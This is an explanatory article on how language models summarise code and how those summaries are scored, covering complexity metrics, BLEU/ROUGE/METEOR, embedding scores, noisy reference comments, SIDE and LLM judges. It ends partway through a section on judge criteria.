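# How well language models explain and summarise code, and why quality falls as programs grow more complex

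## What a code summary is, how a model writes one, and how program complexity is measured

Code summarisation is the automatic writing of plain-language descriptions of what computer code does. The code can range from a few lines to a whole project. Software engineering researchers have worked on the task since about 2010, and since about 2022 they have mostly used large language models. These are neural networks, such as OpenAI's GPT series, that learn from very large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text they receive. Programmers use the summaries as comments and documentation, and to understand code that somebody else wrote. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), a study of developers changing code with a model's help, nine participants found the summaries useful for understanding code they had not written.

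As models write a growing share of new code, a summary may be the only part of a change that a person reads closely before accepting it. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) write in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* that developers increasingly rely on code summaries for documentation, testing and review, and that a wrong summary can waste their time or lead them to false conclusions that cause defects.

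### Summaries, explanations, intent and behaviour

A code summary briefly states what a piece of code does, often in a single sentence. A code explanation is longer and describes how the code works, step by step or part by part. The Python function below takes a list of prices and a limit.

```python
def count_above(prices, limit):
    count = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > limit:
            count += 1
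    return count
```

A programmer could describe it in at least four ways:

- What it does: "Returns how many prices are above the limit."
- How it does it: "Sets a counter to zero, goes through the prices one at a time, adds one whenever a price is greater than the limit, and returns the counter."
- Why it exists: "Tells the checkout page how many items need a manager's approval."
- What happens at an edge case: "A price exactly equal to the limit does not count, and an empty list gives 0."

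The description of what the function does is a summary, and the description of the counter is an explanation. The function's six lines don't mention a checkout page or a manager, so a model that receives only this code has to guess why the function exists or leave that out. The edge case is entirely in the code but depends on one character. If `>` were `>=`, a price equal to the limit would count, and the other three descriptions would barely change.

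Human comments vary in the same way. *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023) uses a scheme that sorts them into what, why, how-to-use, how-it-is-done and property comments (a property is a condition that holds before or after the code runs), plus a class for vague remarks. Two correct comments of different kinds may share hardly any words, which is a problem for overlap metrics, since they count the words a comment shares with one human-written reference.

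How much detail a description needs depends on its use. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) deals with turning code into text and then regenerating code from the text. A summary isn't detailed enough for this, because the text has to cover inputs, outputs, conditions, dependencies, constraints and side effects, which are changes the code makes outside itself, such as writing to a file. The extra detail is a drawback for someone who only wants a general idea of the code, and four participants in the 2025 study of code modification complained that long or detailed summaries slowed them down. So leaving something out doesn't necessarily make a summary bad, but stating something false does. Researchers often use "summary" for both short and detailed descriptions. Khatib and colleagues told their models to "Explain the following code snippet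 in plain English" and called the results summaries, although most people would call them explanations.

A second distinction, between intent and behaviour, matters more for judging accuracy. Intent is what code appears meant to do, and behaviour is what it does when it runs. The two match unless the code has a bug. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Names Disappear* that code carries meaning through two channels. Its structure (the order of statements, the conditions, the flow of data) determines the behaviour, while its identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and classes, convey the intent. Renaming `count_above` to `f` would not change the numbers it returns.

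Khatib and colleagues give an example of a summary that matches a function's intent but not its behaviour. They took a function called `get_min`, which returns the first item of a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest item comes first. Then they changed one index so that the function returned the last item instead. GPT-4, a model from 2023, described both versions as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". This is a fair description of the intent of both versions, since the name and the rest of the code still suggest that the function should return the minimum. But it is wrong about what the edited version does, and would mislead a programmer looking for that bug. Newer models catch many more edits of this sort.

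### How a language model writes the description

Before a model can process code, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often a few characters long. It might split `count_above` into `count`, `_` and `above`, and it also turns indentation and punctuation into tokens. The tokens go into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, a review of 29 studies, write the whole process as

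S = f_θ(P(C; A))

where C is the code, A is whatever the user adds to it, P is the way of putting the two together, f_θ is the model with its learned parameters θ, and S is the resulting summary. The parameters stay fixed throughout. Only the prompt changes from one request to the next, so two people can get quite different descriptions of the same code from the same model.

Zero-shot prompting, the simplest method, gives the model an instruction such as "Summarize the following code" followed by the code. Few-shot prompting adds examples of code with good summaries, from which the model can pick up a project's vocabulary and style. Retrieval-augmented prompting adds related material, such as documentation or similar functions, though irrelevant material can mislead the model. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before summarising. Farjana and colleagues report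 that this helps with functions that have nested loops and conditions but leads to needless wordiness on simple ones.

Given the prompt, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. After "Returns how many prices are", tokens such as "above", "greater" and "over" would all be likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Khatib and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much code and description the model can use in the calculation.

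The model learns these probabilities in training, from a great deal of code alongside comments and discussion of code. Counting loops like the one in `count_above` must have appeared there in many versions. The model doesn't run the program when it generates text, so to tell what `count_above([5, 8], 5)` returns, it has to work out the answer from the code or produce what usually follows similar code. A coding agent, which is a model connected to software that can execute commands, can instead run the function and write its description with the output in the prompt.

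Khatib and colleagues conclude from the fact that models predict likely tokens that models inherently do not understand code, but this does not seem to follow. Predicting the next word of an accurate description may require a model to have worked out, in some way, what the code does, and the training method does not settle whether a given model has done so. A model can write a plausible sentence either by following the code's logic or by recognising a familiar pattern, and on ordinary correct code both lead to the same sentence. To tell them apart, experimenters use unusual code, with planted bugs or scrambled names.

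Earlier systems had a much narrower range. According to *EditSum* (2023), researchers such as Sridhara and colleagues began with templates, which they filled with important content from a method's signature and body; the results read well, but writing templates took expert knowledge, and templates for one project did not work for another. Retrieval systems instead extracted keywords from the code, or found similar code and reused its comment, which might not fit the new code, as *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) notes. Retrieval systems also relied heavily on informative function names and existing comments, according to *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024). Researchers then began to treat the task as translation from code into English. In 2016, Iyer and colleagues published CODE-NN, an early network of this kind. Its attention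 mechanism let it focus on different code tokens as it predicted each word, as *A Convolutional Neural Network for Language-Agnostic Source Code Summarization* (2019) explains. Later networks also used the program's syntax tree or data flow, and from about 2019 researchers moved to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. These specialised networks learned the task from pairs of code and comment, whereas large models need only a prompt and overtook them from 2022 onward.

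### The units that people summarise

The smallest unit commonly summarised is the function, which programmers call a method when it belongs to a class. A class bundles data with the methods that work on it. Larger units are the file, the module (a group of related files, such as a Java package) and the repository, which holds the whole project. Farjana and colleagues also include the code change, whose summary is something like a commit message, a short note on what an edit did and why.

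Most research is at the bottom of this scale, with 22 of the 29 studies in that review dealing with functions. Functions are practical to study because standard datasets of functions with comments already exist, and a function is short enough to leave room in the prompt for examples and other context. But a function cut off from its project often lacks the information that would explain it, as with the checkout page above. Good results on functions therefore may not carry over to larger units.

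*Commenting Higher-level Code Unit* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates file and module summaries with SkyWalking, an open-source Java project. One file in its health-checking module has the summary "Manages health check execution, collects metrics, and schedules periodic health checks." The one-sentence summary of the whole module describes it as periodically evaluating the server's health and offering a service for querying the current status. Because the module contains several files, its summary omits nearly all the detail. A reader learns where to look for health checks, but not what happens when one fails. Code at this scale may also exceed the model's context window or cost too much to send. This is often handled by hierarchical summarisation, in which the model summarises the small units and then summarises those summaries.

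### Measuring how complex a program is

The oldest measure of a program is its length in lines, which can be counted in several ways. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of a tool that analyses Python programs, distinguishes all lines in a file from source lines and from logical lines, each of which holds exactly one statement. `count_above` has six lines by any of these counts. But line counts depend heavily on layout and language. Replacing the function's body with `return sum(p > limit for p in prices)` shortens it to two lines and gives the same answer for any list of numbers.

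In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) proposed measuring decisions instead. At the time, some companies limited the size of program parts, and IBM's limit was 50 lines. McCabe pointed out that 50 lines could hold 25 "if" statements in a row, which allow up to 33.5 million paths through the code, far more than anyone would test. Counting every path is impractical because a loop can make their number infinite. His measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts only independent paths, a basic set that can be combined to produce all the others.

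To calculate it, one draws the program as a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. The complexity is

v = E − N + 2P

with E the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. For `count_above` there are five nodes:

1. set the counter to zero
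2. check whether any prices remain
3. check whether this price is above the limit
4. add one to the counter
5. return the counter

Six edges connect the five nodes: 1→2, 2→3, 2→5, 3→4, 3→2 and 4→2. The program follows 3→2 when the price is not above the limit. So v = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. The three independent paths correspond to an empty list, a list with one price at or below the limit, and a list with one price above it. These lists make a sensible minimal set of tests.

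McCabe proved that v equals the number of decisions plus one, so it can be calculated without drawing the graph. The function has two decisions, the loop and the condition, so v is 3. Radon also counts decisions. `if`, `elif`, `for` and `while` each add one, `else` adds nothing, and every `and` or `or` adds one because it adds another test to the condition. Adding ten plain statements to a function leaves its score unchanged, since each adds one node and one edge, which cancel out.

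P matters when a program has several functions. For a main program and two subroutines, McCabe calculated 13 − 13 + 2 × 3 = 6, which is the sum of the three separate scores. A file of fifty functions with no decisions would score 50, while a single badly tangled function might score 30, so the score for anything larger than one function is partly a measure of size.

Nesting depth is the maximum number of control structures that sit inside one another. In `count_above` the `if` is inside the `for`, so the depth is 2. Cyclomatic complexity does not measure nesting. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) gives the example of a function that finds greatest common divisors using one `if` followed by one `while`. With 15 edges and 14 nodes, its cyclomatic complexity is also 3, but its nesting depth is only 1 because the `if` ends before the `while` begins. In `count_above`, a reader has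 to keep the state of the loop in mind while judging the condition, which is checked again on every pass.

Halstead volume, which Maurice Halstead introduced in the 1970s, measures the quantity of symbols. One counts the operators (such as `>` and `=`) and the operands (the variables and constants they act on). If N is now the total number of both, and η the number of distinct ones, which Halstead called the vocabulary, then

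V = N log₂ η

If keywords such as `for` and `return` count as operators, the body of `count_above` has 15 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 12, so V = 15 × log₂ 12, or about 54. Counting only the comparison and the addition gives 6 symbols, all distinct, and a volume of about 15.5. In *'Software Science' revisited*, Flater (2018) criticises this looseness in the counting, among other things. Flater also argues that volume is best read as the number of bits needed to encode the program, which makes it a measure of size, so its correlation with lines of code "should surprise no one". A study that finds language models making more errors as Halstead volume rises may therefore have found little more than that errors rise with length.

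Researchers combine these measures into bands. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) places a function in the low band if its cyclomatic complexity is 1 to 3 and its nesting depth is at most 1, and in the high band if its complexity is at least 7 or its depth is at least 4. When the two measures disagree, the higher band applies. `count_above` is therefore in the medium band, because its complexity is low but its depth is medium, while the greatest-common-divisor function is in the low band. The complexity threshold for the high band is modest, since McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 for a well-made function and found routines in working systems with scores above 40.

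McCabe designed his measure to help human programmers and testers, and there is some evidence that it does. In a set of 24 troublesome Fortran routines from a graphics system, he found that the ranking by complexity closely matched the ranking by reliability. This does not show whether it also tracks what is hard for a language model, and some researchers have proposed measures built for models instead. All four measures also miss things that could plausibly matter to a model. They do not account for whether names are helpful or misleading, whether threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) may interfere with each other, or whether a function depends on code in a different file. Esfahani and colleagues themselves note that a model may fail because the relevant information is scattered across files, even when every function is simple.

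## Scoring a summary by its word overlap with a reference

Testing whether summaries get worse as programs get more complex also requires a way to score the summaries. Programmers can rate them, but this is slow and expensive, so most researchers compare each generated summary with a reference summary, a comment that a human wrote for the same code. The simplest comparisons count shared words. Of the 29 studies that Farjana and colleagues reviewed, 22 report at least one of these overlap metrics, most often BLEU. All of these metrics assume that a summary is better the more its text resembles the reference, as Mastropaolo and Di Penta (2023) explain in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*.

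### How BLEU works

Machine translation researchers introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to compare a program's translation of a sentence with a human one. It is based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

Take the `get_min` function that Khatib and colleagues used, which returns the smallest item in a heap, and suppose that it returns None when the heap is empty. The reference summary is "returns the smallest element in the heap". A model writes "returns the largest element in the heap", which is false. The first step is to count how many of the model's n-grams also occur in the reference:

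- single words: 6 of 7 (all except "largest")
- pairs: 4 of 6
- runs of three: 2 of 5
- runs of four: 1 of 4 ("element in the heap")

These fractions are the n-gram precisions p₁ to p₄. The counts are clipped, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the useless summary "the the the the" would have perfect word precision, because "the" is in the reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so only two of the four words count.

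The second step combines the four precisions into a geometric mean, and the third multiplies this by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For the false summary, the mean is (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.49. The summary is as long as the reference, so the penalty is 1 and the score stays at 0.49. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100, which gives 49 here.

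The brevity penalty (BP) stops a model from getting a high score by writing only the few words it predicts with the most confidence. If a summary has c words and the reference has r, and c is less than r, then BP = e^(1 − r/c). The summary "returns the smallest element" has perfect precision at every n-gram length, but it has four words and the reference has seven, so its score is e^(1 − 7/4), or about 0.47. This is slightly below the false summary's score, even though the shorter summary is correct and tells a reader who can see the heap class everything they need.

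A correct summary in different words scores far lower. "Gives back the minimum value, or None if empty" shares only the word "the" with the reference. It has no word pairs or longer sequences in common with it, so three of the four precisions are zero. The score uses their geometric mean, which is zero if any factor is zero, so the score is 0.

Zeros like this are common with one-sentence summaries, and researchers often avoid them by smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. One popular method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the first. This raises the true summary's score from 0 to 0.12, but also raises the false one's from 0.49 to 0.59.

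### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For the false summary this is "returns the element in the heap", which has six words. Precision is the subsequence's length divided by the summary's length, and recall is the subsequence's length divided by the reference's length. ROUGE-L is a weighted average of the two. Both are 6/7 here, so the score is 0.86.

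METEOR also combines precision and recall, but it accepts more kinds of match. It matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "returns" and "returning", and then synonyms. The original version gives recall nine times the weight of precision and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered rather than next to each other.

The table gives the three scores for four summaries of `get_min`. BLEU is unsmoothed, ROUGE-L weights precision and recall equally, and METEOR matches only identical words.

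| Summary | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns the largest element in the heap | no | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| gives back the minimum value, or None if empty | yes | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| returns the smallest element | yes | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| returns the smallest element in the heap without removing it, or None if the heap is empty | yes | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

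If METEOR's dictionary lists "minimum" as a synonym of "smallest", the second summary's score rises to about 0.26, still far below that of the false one. The last summary repeats the whole reference and adds two true facts. These additions lower its precision, so BLEU and ROUGE-L rank it below the false summary, but METEOR, which emphasises recall, ranks it slightly above.

### Embedding scores

Overlap metrics give every word the same importance. Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, point out that replacing "delete" with "remove" or with "add" lowers a summary's word-overlap score by the same amount, even though "remove" does no harm and "add" ruins the summary.

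Embedding scores are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a word or sentence, and texts with similar uses get similar vectors. Sentence-BERT produces one vector for each sentence, and two sentences are usually scored by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore instead gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it, matches every word with its most similar counterpart in the other text, and calculates precision and recall from those similarities. Haque and colleagues give the example of "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event", which have only "the" in common but are close in meaning, so their vectors should be close too.

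Embeddings should therefore raise the score of the true summary of `get_min` that begins "gives back the minimum value". They are probably less useful for catching the false one. Embedding vectors reflect how people use words, and people use "largest" and "smallest" in nearly the same sentences, so the false summary is likely to stay close to the reference.

### Different BLEU scores for the same summaries

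In practice, people calculate BLEU in several ways. Suppose a test set consists of the first two summaries in the table. Averaging their separate scores gives 0.24. Adding up their n-gram counts first and calculating one score for the whole set, as BLEU's inventors intended, gives 0.21. Smoothing each score and then averaging gives 0.36.

*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* measured how much this matters in published research by training five neural networks that predate large language models and scoring their output with six BLEU variants from earlier papers. Identical summaries from one network, Deepcom, scored anywhere from 12 to 40 depending on the variant. The ranking of the networks changed too. Astattgru beat CodeNN on the variant that pools the counts but lost to it on the other five.

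Some of the differences came from faulty software. With one smoothing method, CodeNN's summaries scored 36.5, 42.4 or 28.4 depending on the version of NLTK, a popular Python language toolkit. In one version, a precision could exceed 700%. The researchers reported the bug, and the toolkit's maintainers accepted their correction. The researchers also found papers that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers, even though the two sets were calculated with different variants of the metric.

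Duplicates in the data had an even larger effect. About 20% of the code in one popular dataset was an exact duplicate. After the researchers removed duplicates from its test set, CodeNN's pooled score fell from 26.0 to 8.9. So comparing BLEU scores from two papers means little unless both used the same script and test data.

### How well the scores match human ratings

In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) tested whether people prefer the summaries of the model with the higher score. They used 383 Java functions and five summarisation models, and 226 people rated the summaries for overall quality from 0 to 100.

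Five models make only ten pairs, too few to show how large a difference in score must be to be meaningful. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, describe how Roy and colleagues addressed this by adding synthetic models. To make a synthetic model 1% better than a real one, they replaced 1% of the real model's summaries with higher-rated summaries from the other models. They then compared the 100 synthetic and five real models in pairs, checking whether a significant difference in score came with a significant difference in the human marks.

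When two models were less than two points apart on a 100-point scale, no metric reliably showed which one people preferred. With a gap of two to five points, METEOR and chrF, a metric that counts matching runs of characters, were highly reliable, but BLEU was not. At every size of gap, BLEU was the metric most likely to indicate a difference that human raters did not see. Papers had often claimed progress based on smaller gaps than these. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other systems, since the synthetic models were mixtures of the same five sets of summaries. But Evtikhiev and Sokolov found similar thresholds for models that generate code, at two points on one dataset and five on another.

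Haque and colleagues evaluated individual summaries instead of whole models. They hired 30 professional Java programmers, with an average of 9.3 years of Java experience, who all reviewed the same 210 methods in about three and a half hours. For each method, half of the programmers rated the generated summary and half rated the reference, for accuracy, completeness and conciseness. Everyone then saw the other summary and judged how similar the two were. The generated summaries came from attendgru, a basic neural network that was already out of date at the time.

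The next table gives Spearman correlations between each metric and the programmers' ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | Similarity to reference | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
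| Programmers' own similarity rating | – | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Sentence-BERT did best overall, though on accuracy it was barely ahead of ROUGE-L, a plain overlap metric. Even the programmers' own judgements of how similar a summary was to the reference had a correlation of only 0.55 with their judgements of its accuracy (bottom row). An automatic score that perfectly reproduced their similarity judgements would do no better, and Sentence-BERT is already close.

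Newer embeddings have improved on Sentence-BERT, but not by much. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, reused the human ratings that Roy and colleagues had collected. For overall quality, the correlation with those ratings was 0.28 for BLEU, 0.36 for Sentence-BERT, and 0.43 for voyage-code-3, a recent commercial embedding model.

### What changed with large language models

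The summaries in these rating studies came from networks that had learned to imitate reference comments. Large language models were trained on far more text and have their own writing style. *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and two smaller open models, CodeLlama-Instruct and StarChat-β. Fifteen volunteers with at least three years of programming experience rated summaries of 150 functions from 1 to 5. The reference was mixed in with the models' summaries, so the volunteers didn't know which was which.

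| Summary from | Java: rating | Java: BLEU | Python: rating | Python: BLEU | C: rating | C: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comment | 3.19 | – | 3.56 | – | 3.05 | – |
| StarChat-β | 3.18 | 18.95 | 3.14 | 18.35 | 3.49 | 15.58 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 3.93 | 13.00 | 3.88 | 16.04 | 4.15 | 10.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 12.49 | 4.16 | 11.95 | 4.06 | 12.06 |
| GPT-4 | 4.17 | 9.46 | 4.06 | 14.07 | 4.25 | 10.07 |

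In all three languages, BLEU ranks the four models in the reverse of the volunteers' order. StarChat-β is clearly last with the volunteers and first with BLEU every time, though with 50 functions per language, small differences among the other three models may be chance. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, also reversed the volunteers' order on Java and C, and its scores for the four models were within two points of one another in each language.

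Google published a guide to interpreting BLEU scores that classes anything under 10 as almost useless. GPT-4's Java summaries scored under 10, although the volunteers rated them 4.17 out of 5. The guide is about translation, and BLEU variants differ, but no choice of variant would explain the reversed order.

Length is probably part of the explanation. Unless the prompt prevents it, large language models tend to write summaries longer than the programmers' comments, and any correct detail missing from the reference lowers precision, as with the 17-word summary of `get_min`. But the 2024 experiment asked for a short, one-sentence comment, so differences in wording and emphasis must matter too.

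The effect also distorts research on prompts. Farjana and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and Uddin in which giving a model one example raised its BLEU score from 12.81 to 20.63. An example shows the model how a dataset's comments are usually worded, which raises overlap whether or not the content improves. When GPT-4 rated its own summaries in the 2024 study, adding four examples slightly lowered the ratings in all three languages.

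Commit messages have the same problem. Farjana and colleagues report that in a study by Zhang and colleagues, human evaluators judged a model's message the best in 78% of cases, often over the programmer's own, and that BLEU and ROUGE scores matched these judgments only weakly. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where scores from METEOR, the best of the overlap metrics it tested, differed from human judgments. Many of the generated messages were better than the reference but shared almost no words with it, so METEOR ranked them near the bottom.

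A model can also score too high, because one that has memorised a reference comment word for word would get a perfect overlap score without analysing the function. The references come mostly from public code, which large language models are also trained on. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had to drop Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, from one of their tests because it was reproducing the reference answers.

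### The quality of the reference comments

All of these metrics treat the reference as the right answer. The reference is usually a comment that researchers extracted automatically from GitHub, and it may be bad because the extraction damaged it or the programmer wrote it poorly.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, studied the first problem in four of the most popular datasets. Nine people sorted 1,600 pairs of code and comment into 12 kinds of noise, and the researchers then built a tool to detect these kinds automatically. It found noise in 31% to 66% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. Some of the references were:

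- "returns the high value", cut off in the middle of a sentence because the original comment continued on the next line
- "jsonarray bean list arraylist", left over after the extraction deleted the Chinese words from a comment
- "description of the method", a placeholder that nobody had filled in
- "do we need to show the upgrade wizard prompt", a question from one developer to another

A model that correctly described any of these methods would score close to zero. The noise also affects training. When Shi and colleagues trained three older models on the cleaned datasets, the models' BLEU-4 scores rose by 21% to 27%.

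Reference summaries can be inaccurate even in a cleaned dataset. The dataset that Haque and colleagues used had already been heavily filtered, but programmers still tended to disagree that its references were accurate. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the references averaged 3.05 for accuracy, while summaries generated by a neural network averaged 2.64. The references did better on completeness, averaging 2.47 against 2.85. For a method called `buildSpatialQueryString`, the network wrote "build a query from the given string", which adds little to the method's name. The reference mentioned spatial queries and the syntax of a particular search plugin. Raters found the network's summary more accurate and the reference more complete.

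Poor references limit what the scores can show. A model gets the highest score by matching the reference, even when the reference is wrong or terse. Many references also repeat words from the function's name, so a model can match those words without using the function's body. Better embeddings cannot remove this limit, because they only measure the distance to the same reference more precisely.

Detailed references don't fully solve the problem either. The 2025 study of commit messages found that the longer a reference is, the more of its details a generated message has to repeat to get good recall, even if the message is fine without them.

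### Why long programs make this worse

Most one-sentence descriptions of `get_min` mention the smallest item and the heap, but descriptions of a twenty-file module can vary much more. One programmer might describe what SkyWalking's health-checking module is for, a second might list its main classes, and a third might explain how to add a new check. All three could be correct while sharing hardly any words. BLEU's original definition allows several references for each text, which could in principle cover these differences, but Haque and colleagues note that code summarisation datasets almost always have just one. Collecting several good descriptions of every module would take a lot of expert time.

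The reference also leaves out more of a larger program. Suppose a model adds a detail to the `get_min` reference and writes "returns the smallest element in the heap without removing it". Its BLEU score is 0.64. If the model writes "after removing it" instead, the summary is wrong in a way that could cause a bug, but the score is the same because neither ending is in the reference. No metric that compares only the two texts can reliably distinguish true additions from false ones. This affects a few words in the summary of a short function, but nearly everything in a detailed summary of a module with a one-sentence reference.

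If BLEU falls as programs get longer, the summaries may contain more errors, or there may be more ways to write a good one. Telling these apart requires checking the summaries against the code. SIDE, a trained score from Mastropaolo and Di Penta, does this, and so do LLM judges, which are language models that are given the code and asked to rate the summary.

Some researchers who summarise larger units of code have already stopped using overlap scores. According to Farjana and colleagues, Sun and colleagues had five engineers and GPT-4 rate their file and module summaries and reported no automatic metric, and Zhu and colleagues did much the same in a study of whole repositories. Dhulshette and colleagues did calculate overlap scores for their summaries of a large Java system from the telecom industry. Their LLM judge's ratings correlated at about 0.70 to 0.85 with BERTScore and other semantic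 scores, but only at 0.25 to 0.45 with BLEU and ROUGE.

### Where the scores are still useful

Overlap metrics remain popular despite these problems. Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at ten code summarisation papers from 2024 and found that six used only overlap metrics. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) attributes this popularity to simplicity and reproducibility, which are real advantages. Anybody with the same summaries, references and script gets the same score, whereas two groups of human raters will differ, and a commercial language model may change from month to month. Overlap metrics also run on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. At the prices Robinson and Kummerfeld report, scoring 10,000 summaries costs about 2 cents with the embedding model voyage-code-3 and about $240 with Anthropic's language model Claude as the judge.

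Overlap scores also track human judgement to some extent. In the data from Haque and colleagues, scores on every metric, including BLEU, differed between the summaries that programmers considered accurate and those they didn't (p < 0.001). The match is closer when scores are averaged over many summaries. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, five annotators rated how similar 300 generated summaries were to their references. The best variant of BLEU had a correlation of 0.75 with these ratings for single summaries and 0.84 for groups of 100. Farjana and colleagues list several studies in which people preferred the system with the higher overlap scores, including one by Zhou and colleagues where twelve experts preferred a system with much higher BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores.

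Overlap metrics work best for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one model, on the same references, when their scores differ by well over five points. Comparing a model that learned to imitate the references with one that did not is risky, as the reversed rankings from 2024 show.

Overlap scores are reasonable to use in more cases when the references are good. *Precision in Practice* (2026), a study of code summarisation in industry, relies on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and Sentence-BERT for benchmarks whose references had passed a strict company review, because a new comment's similarity to an approved one is some evidence that reviewers would accept it. For open-source code, where the style and quality of comments vary, the same study adds an LLM judge. *Assertion-Aware Test Code Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) also adds one, because models often write better comments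 than the human-written references.

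## Using a trained scorer or a language model as the judge

SIDE and LLM judges score a summary against the code itself. For example, the summary "returns the largest element in the heap" is false for `get_min` regardless of the reference comment, and anyone who reads the function can see that. Because neither method needs a reference, both can also be used to look for poor comments in existing code.

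### SIDE

Mastropaolo, Di Penta and colleagues built SIDE (Summary alIgnment to coDe sEmantics) on MPNet, a network of 110 million parameters that had already learned English from 160 GB of general text. They then trained it by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place matching items close together and mismatched ones far apart. Each training example has three parts: a Java method, a comment that suits it and a comment that doesn't. The network turns all three into vectors, and training reduces the triplet loss

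L = max(0, d(code, good comment) − d(code, bad comment) + m)

where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero when the bad comment is farther from the code than the good one by at least m. SIDE's score for a new summary is the cosine between the summary's vector and the code's, so it runs from −1 to 1.

The good comments came from the documentation of 164,923 Java methods. For most of the bad ones, the researchers took a comment from some other method. These are easy to spot, since a comment about parsing dates does not belong to a method about heaps. So they added hard negatives, which are comments from inside a method that describe less than a quarter of its statements. But only about 15% of the methods had such a comment, and adding them made almost no difference to the results.

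The researchers compared SIDE with 39 other metrics on 5,201 of the human ratings that Roy and colleagues had collected. SIDE had the strongest relationship with the ratings on every quality they measured. With both scales running from 0 to 5, one extra point on SIDE raised the odds of a higher rating for content adequacy by 63%. The second-highest figure was 37%, for a crude measure, the share of a summary's words that also appear in the code. Sentence-BERT, the strongest of the metrics that use a reference, had a figure of 11%. Much of SIDE's advantage may therefore come from using the code at all.

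In one case the reference was only a note that the method was not yet documented. SIDE gave the generated description 0.91, and the human raters also liked it. In another, a poor summary matched the reference exactly, so it got top marks on the overlap metrics but only 0.15 from SIDE. However, SIDE gave 0.87 to a correct but very generic summary that the raters marked down.

SIDE probably detects irrelevant summaries better than false ones. The random negatives were off topic and the hard negatives were incomplete, so the training included few if any comments that were on topic but wrong. SIDE probably would not reliably distinguish "smallest" from "largest" in a summary of `get_min`. It also cuts off its input after 512 tokens, so the end of a long function does not affect the score. It was trained only on Java. When Robinson and Kummerfeld tested it on another set of ratings, its correlation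 with human judgements of adequacy was 0.26 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

### What goes into an LLM judge and what comes out

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies, describe a judge as a function:

judge(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation (rating one item, comparing two or ranking several), C is the criteria, X is the item being judged and R is an optional reference. For code summarisation, X must include both the code and the summary. The output Y is a score, a ranking or a choice. E is an optional explanation, and F is optional advice on improving the item.

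The prompt from Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, is typical, and other researchers have reused it. It contains a function and a comment, and asks for a rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) and a reason on each of three criteria:

- content adequacy: how far the comment covers all the information that a reader could infer from the code
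- conciseness: how far the comment contains unnecessary information
- fluency and understandability: how easy the comment is to read and understand

None of these criteria measures only whether the comment is true. A summary that covers everything but gets one condition wrong should lose marks for content adequacy, but the prompt doesn't specify how many. The definition of conciseness is also awkward, because it describes the opposite of conciseness even though a score of 5 still means "very good".

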